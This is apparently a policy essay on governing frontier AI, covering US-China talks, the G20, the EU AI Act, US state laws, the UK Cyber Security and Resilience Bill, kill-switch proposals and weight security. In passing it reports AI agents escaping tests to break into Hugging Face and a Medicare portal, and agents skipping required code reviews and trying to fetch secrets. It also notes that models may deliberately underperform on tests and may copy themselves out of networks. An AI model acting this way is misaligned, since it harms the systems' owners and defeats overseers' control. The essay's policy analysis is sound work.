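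David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to be disastrous, sympathised with the aim but thought the threshold for acting was too vague and might come too late. Disagreement over what counts as recursive self-improvement supports his objection. A government that promised to act when a rival's AI began improving itself would already have had to act under Amodei's definition, and might learn too late under AISI's.

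The other worry is war, because a state that thinks its rival is months from superintelligence has a reason to attack early, and its evidence may be poor. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that this danger exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and that clear warnings reduce it. That is a fair reason to discuss sabotage openly, but it is a weaker reason to think sabotage would keep the peace, since warnings may not prevent much if neither side can see the line they refer to.

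The July attack on Hugging Face raises a problem that the 2025 paper could hardly have anticipated. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main intrusion to work out that its own agents were responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have spent those days believing that Washington had begun to sabotage it. Under a policy of mutual sabotage, an attack by an escaped agent would look like a deliberate act by a government. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would help, provided that someone answers it and the company has told its own government what happened.

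### The G20 route

As of early December, the presidents were expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The agenda gives little reason to expect limits on AI. The American presidency has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, put deregulation at the centre, and presented AI as a field for innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026).

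Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a day before he announced guardrails with Xi. The two statements can be reconciled, since he seems willing to accept limits he negotiates with the one country he regards as a competitor, "the two of us", but not limits that twenty governments write together. At least officially, China wants almost the reverse, a world organisation in which developing countries have a large role.

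Burnham, who hopes to get a Manchester Compact out of the G20 next year, therefore has a narrower task than his speeches suggest. A compact cannot make the United States and China trust each other, but if they reach an agreement, the G20 could extend it to countries that could otherwise be used to get round it. Its members include Japan and South Korea, which supply much of the chip industry, the European Union, where a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and India and Saudi Arabia, which are building data centres. But Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, is not a member, and China would not agree to its joining. Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, is not a member either.

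Britain would also have to decide what to ask for first. A common format for reporting incidents would require little from the two large powers, and it would show whether either will report bad news to the other. Limits on training would require inspection that neither has agreed to discuss in public. Progress in Miami would mean Trump and Xi naming the officials who will run the incident channel and setting a date for specialists to meet. Without those steps, the G20 has nothing to build on in 2027.

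## What governments would have to build, and how fast

Any government can prepare for superintelligence at home, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement. A government that took the subject seriously would want to test models before release, hear about accidents quickly and have the legal power to stop a dangerous system. It would also need laboratories that can protect their models from theft, hospitals and utilities that can survive an attack, a plan for people who lose their jobs, and one senior minister in charge of all this. Parts of each exist already. The European Union has the strongest legal powers and Britain has the best-known testers. The United States has most of the laboratories but relies on their voluntary cooperation.

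### Testing by invitation and testing by right

The British and American testing bodies differ more in funding than in law. According to Associated Press figures carried by ABC News, the British AISI has roughly $80 million a year and the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The figures don't come from published accounts, but the gap is wide enough that moderate errors wouldn't close it.

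Neither body can make a company hand over a model. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the Executive Office of the President's June order on cyber defence and testing, also makes the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the agencies got a new task without a promise of new money.

Suppose a laboratory has one model that it plans to sell in June and a stronger one that only its own researchers use, to write training software. If testers need the company's invitation, it can offer them the first model two weeks before launch, through the interface its customers use, and not mention the second. Testers who suspect that the second exists can ask about it, but they may not press the company because they want to be invited again next year. If testers have a legal right of access, they can choose to test the second model, set the date and demand a version without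 safeguards, and the company pays a fine if it refuses.

Voluntary access can show outsiders more than compulsory inspection would. METR saw more of Anthropic's internal data this autumn than most inspectors could demand, because the company chose to show it. A company that faces a fine may supply only what the law requires, after legal review. Bank supervisors face the same tension. They depend on frank conversations with banks, but banks are frank partly because supervisors can order them to answer.

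### What the EU can do, and what it has done

The European Commission comes closest to having a legal right to test models. Under the AI Act, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly the risk of harm on a very large scale, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Sanders-Casar bill would reportedly halt development at the same threshold, while the AI Act lets the developer continue but requires it to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

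Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by requesting documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrective steps and issuing fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam thinks an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt more than a fine, and he expects such corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

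The AI Office used the mildest of these powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests for information to makers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". If the answers are inadequate, the office's next step would be to evaluate the model itself. By early December nobody seems to have reported an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

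Supporters of the Act want the Commission to go further soon. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI said in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Six months from August ends in early February 2027. The Commission prefers a "constructive dialogue" with companies, and it has reason to be careful, because Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law. Meta has declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that most large developers use to show compliance, so the Commission will have to examine Meta's compliance another way.

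The Act has a gap in its coverage of models used inside the companies that build them, which is where the 2026 accidents happened. It applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and its recitals exclude some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. A laboratory that kept its strongest model in-house to do research could argue that the Act does not cover that model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were in training or tests at the time.

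### Law in the American states and in Britain

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the main American ones are California's and New York's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for those reports and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires state approval before a model is released or creates a public team to test models.

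State senator Jerry McNerney's first draft of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. Using private certifiers could bring in expertise faster than a state can hire it. But developers would choose their certifier, and a certifier that failed too many models could lose customers, much as credit-rating agencies competed before 2008 for the banks whose securities they rated.

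Congress may soon change which laws states can enforce. Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. States could then pass stricter laws, which the Trump administration has been trying to stop.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill started as an update to rules for essential services, and it covers hospitals, energy, water, transport and large online services. It would add data centres of one megawatt or more, many firms that run other companies' IT, and organisations that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of household appliances, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figure used earlier for large training runs, one megawatt can power about 700 advanced chips, so the Bill would cover fairly small sites.

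In February 2026 a minister rejected amendments on AI incidents because the Bill was "technology-agnostic", according to the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The government did not table its own AI clause until 19 October, three months after the Hugging Face attack. Accounts of that clause differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test them and punish refusal. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both could turn out to be right, because the extent of the power will depend on secondary legislation and consultation with industry, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber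 threats* reports will follow.

Smith worries that companies will respond by releasing models late in Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer and needs the newest models to find flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier-AI law at the time, so other causes, such as privacy rules or the cost of launching in a smaller market, must explain part of both figures.

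Here is how the main rules compared in early December.

| Rule | In force? | Whom it binds | Deadline for reporting an incident | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the code of practice | Loss of market access; 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
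| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | 24 hours, then a fuller report by 72 hours | Fines linked to turnover |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No company, because taking part is voluntary | None | None |

### Hearing about accidents in days

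Fast reporting requires a duty on AI developers as well as on the organisations attacked. If the Bill were in force in 2027 and an AI agent broke into a British hospital, as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the hospital would have 24 hours from becoming aware of the incident to report it to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But the Australian agency learned of its break-in only from OpenAI's email, so a deadline that bound only the victim would not have started until September.

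American state law makes developers responsible for reporting incidents but defines incidents narrowly. California mostly counts events that kill or injure someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It told the Australians about the Medicare incident 29 days after recording it, which would clearly be too late by that standard if the EU decided that such a breach counts.

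Near misses are harder for governments to detect than breaches. Jack Miller of the AI firm HelmGuard writes that its own agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. He writes that the British Bill would leave companies to decide whether to report such a case. When Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons what the AI clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Ministers are still studying how to collect reports of near misses. Airlines have long encouraged pilots to report their own mistakes by protecting them from punishment in most cases. AI engineers would need similar protection, because the most important reports would embarrass their employers.

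The EU partly addresses this with an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge of a general-purpose model's developer. The AI Office can send them follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox without learning who they are. The OpenAI staff who saw agents reaching the internet in May would have had something useful to report. Companies that build products on another firm's model have a separate channel for complaints. In Washington, Emil Michael's planned early-notice system would serve part of the same purpose.

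### Stopping a dangerous system

To stop an AI system, a regulator can order the company to withdraw it, as the EU can within its own market. The state can also cut off the computers the system runs on, the so-called kill switch.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a kill switch amendment to the British Bill, with support from ControlAI and 11 MPs. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, rehearse its use regularly, and put protections in place before restarting. Operators would have received as much notice as possible and could have gone to the High Court.

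The emergency that would justify using such powers is hard to define. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) sets two conditions. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that at least one relevant computer system has been compromised, and that an AI system in a data centre contributed to it. A criminal who used a chatbot to write a phishing email and so got into one water company's network could satisfy both. Limiting the power to real emergencies would therefore depend almost entirely on the separate test of catastrophic risk.

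The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. But on 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that it was exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Days later, peers called for a British kill switch. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the reply that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A British switch would stop a model running in Slough, but not the same model running in Virginia or downloaded copies of an open-weight one. If British hospitals depended on the model in Virginia, American officials could switch it off.

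### Guarding the model files

A model's trained parameters, known as its weights, are small enough to steal. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of about a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the laboratory limited all traffic leaving that part of its network to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, giving staff many chances to notice it. Such limits also hinder an AI agent that tries to copy itself out of the network.

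Governments have left most of the work of securing AI models to the companies that build them. The EU requires makers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and the buildings it sits in, and its first set of requests, in August, asked how they guard against physical, human and AI-related threats. California requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights. Neither law sets a required level of protection, although the think tank RAND proposed a five-level scale in 2024, with the highest level meant to withstand the most capable states. Few companies could reach that level without help that only a state can give, such as vetting staff, sharing secret intelligence about attackers and sending government hackers to test the defences.

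Securing AI laboratories is perhaps the task with the widest appeal. The Trump administration wants to keep American models out of China's hands, advocates of pacing AI development want a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, and companies want to protect an expensive asset. The main drawback is that tighter security would make it harder for laboratories to admit outside evaluators or employ researchers from abroad.

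### Hospitals, wages and the minister

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks in the year covered by its latest review, 80 of them nationally significant. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British trade body techUK, says the NCSC expects that by 2028 someone will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. Britain is responding with Cyber Shield, an automated defence system that the NCSC and the culture department are building over five years, and Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search government code for flaws. Cyber Shield began in 2026, so it will end in 2031, three years after the date in the forecast.

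Most successful attacks still exploit known flaws and weak passwords, so defenders mainly lack the people and money to fix old systems. Washington has not clearly supplied either. The June order only asked the budget office to find out whether existing grants could support work on detecting flaws. Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure such as power stations, according to Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen an Hacker verboten werden* (2026). Criminals would have less reason to attack hospitals that cannot pay. But a hospital without backups might permanently lose its patients' records, so hospitals need working backups before the ban takes effect.

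Plans for job losses are the least developed. Narayan promised in October that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change", but the promise came with no payment, budget or trigger. Britain has set up a large income scheme quickly before. It announced the pandemic furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and took the first claims a month later, because the tax office already had monthly pay records for most employees. If one in 20 of about 30 million employees lost their jobs to AI and the state paid each £2,000 a month, the bill would be £36 billion a year. Furlough was designed on the assumption that the old jobs would come back, whereas a scheme for people replaced by AI would have to pay for retraining or for income without an obvious end date. Any such scheme would depend on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take services offline after November's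 cyber-attack.

Britain has gone some way towards putting one senior person in charge. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table and will chair the new committee on AI himself. But responsibility is still split between departments. The AI Security Institute sits in the Cabinet Office, the culture department sponsors the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because the technology department that wrote it no longer exists, and another department pays benefits. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, partly because the Bill covers only 12 sectors, but the government has so far rejected a single regulator. Clayton has a comparable coordinating role in Washington. Coordinators can settle disputes only if other departments must accept their decisions, and it is not clear that Narayan's seat or Clayton's chairmanship gives either of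 them control of other departments' budgets.

The argument against putting one minister in charge of all AI policy is that a single mistake could affect every area at once. A separate health regulator might not accept that a model is safe for hospitals, even after the AI minister has approved it. One compromise is to make the minister responsible for frontier models and emergencies, and leave hiring software, medical devices and loans to the regulators that know those fields.

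### How far AI moves while a law is in preparation

A rough measure of the cost of delay comes from METR's time horizons. If a law takes L months to apply and horizons double every d months, they grow in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Horizons grow 64-fold in 24 months if they double every four months, and about 11-fold if they double every seven.

| Months until the law applies | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if horizons double every 7 months |
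|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |

Starting from 16 hours, 64-fold growth gives about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, and elevenfold growth gives about 170 hours, or a working month. Legislators who begin today therefore cannot know whether they would be writing for systems that can do one month's work or six months' work on their own, at a 50% success rate.

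Legislation can take longer than the 24 months assumed here. The British government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. The Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December 2026, nearly 29 months after the announcement, and regulations still have to follow. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 60 minutes to at least 16 hours. But the delay also did some good, because a Bill passed in spring 2026 would not have included a clause on AI agents.

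The 64 is not a forecast. Progress has depended on fast-growing spending, and if each further year needs four times as much computing as the last, two years of progress would need 16 times as much, plus the electricity to run it. METR saw no serious limit coming within 12 months, but a two-year law extends beyond that. METR's November tests also suggested that horizons are a doubtful guide to messy work. Companies may slow down by choice, as several did this autumn. Growth could also be faster than either rate if automated research speeds up, so even the higher figure could be too low.

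A horizon 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as dangerous. Some dangers appear once a model can do a particular thing, such as take over a hospital's network unaided, and further gains in capability add less danger after that. Other dangers depend on access, so even a very capable model cannot switch off a power grid it has no connection to.

### Four replies to the delay

Legislators can write a law now that takes effect only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. It might require outside approval before a laboratory uses any model that can complete a specified simulated break-in, without help, in half of its attempts. People who think superintelligence is decades away can vote for such a law, since it costs companies little until a model passes the test. The June order already uses measured cyber ability to decide which models it covers, though only for voluntary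 measures. An ability trigger also covers small models made capable by better training methods, which compute thresholds miss.

The difficult part is measuring how dangerous a model is. Models increasingly recognise tests and might perform badly on purpose, companies could avoid running a test they expect to trigger the law, and a test can go out of date before Parliament has approved its replacement. False alarms are also likely when dangerous models are rare. Suppose regulators test 40 new models a year, one of which is truly dangerous, with a test that catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time. On average it will flag about two safe models and 0.9 dangerous ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. The first response to an alarm should therefore be small and reversible, such as a second test by another team within a fortnight. Regulators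 should ban release only if the second test also flags the model.

Delegated powers also shorten the delay. A legislature passes a broad law once, and ministers or regulators fill in and update the details. The European Commission can use such powers to change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. A British policy statement on the NCSC's website lists flexibility to update the rules among the aims of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to a UK government factsheet, secondary legislation will set out regulated organisations' duties on supply-chain risks. The government had to justify the powers it was giving ministers in a memorandum for the Commons in November 2025, another for the Lords in June 2026 and a supplementary one that August, according to a list kept by the UK Parliament.

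In March, British peers debated whether to let ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said there was "no stable technological line" between kinds of chatbot and that "flexibility is essential". Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on online safety, objected that one person in one department would have "absolute power to change absolutely everything" that years of debate had produced, as de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but they normally cannot amend them and rarely reject any.

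A minister can also use such a power to loosen the rules. To please a large investor, a minister could raise a threshold until it no longer covered anyone, and this would attract less notice than a change in the law. Parliament could guard against this by limiting how far the minister may move a threshold, by making each power expire after a few years unless MPs renew it, and by requiring the minister to publish the testers' advice. The question of how to prevent misuse is more pressing for Sobel's amendment and the government's own AI clause, since both concern powers to act against named companies.

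Emergency powers are faster still and easier to abuse. A government that could close a data centre on suspicion might also close one that hosts an opposition newspaper. It could also make an honest mistake. OpenAI needed nine days to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a minister acting on day two could have shut the wrong building, perhaps one that stored hospital records. A High Court hearing would protect the owners, but it would not help patients who had already been harmed. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 offers a precedent. Under it, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. An AI version could add a judge on call and compensation for operators shut down by mistake.

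Governments can start with measures that would be worth their cost even if AI progress stalled next year. A hospital with tested backups recovers faster from a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a teenager, a criminal gang or an escaped AI agent. Laboratories that secure their model weights also keep out commercial spies, and incident reporting rules give regulators a record to consult when the next accident happens.

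These steps also carry risks, though smaller ones. A register of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any spy who obtained it, which is one reason the British government wants to restrict international sharing of such information to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence allies. Monitoring AI agents can expand into monitoring the employees who work with them. Ministers can also use easy measures as an excuse to delay harder ones, even though better hospital passwords don't help anyone determine whether a laboratory's next model is under control.

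A government can sometimes pass a law in much less than 24 months. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, with little time to examine it. Ministers who expect to legislate in a crisis could publish a draft emergency bill now, revise it in response to opponents' criticism and keep it ready. They cannot keep enforcement staff in reserve in the same way. AISI has had three years to gather its hundred or so technical experts, and any agency enforcing an emergency law would need people like them on the first day.
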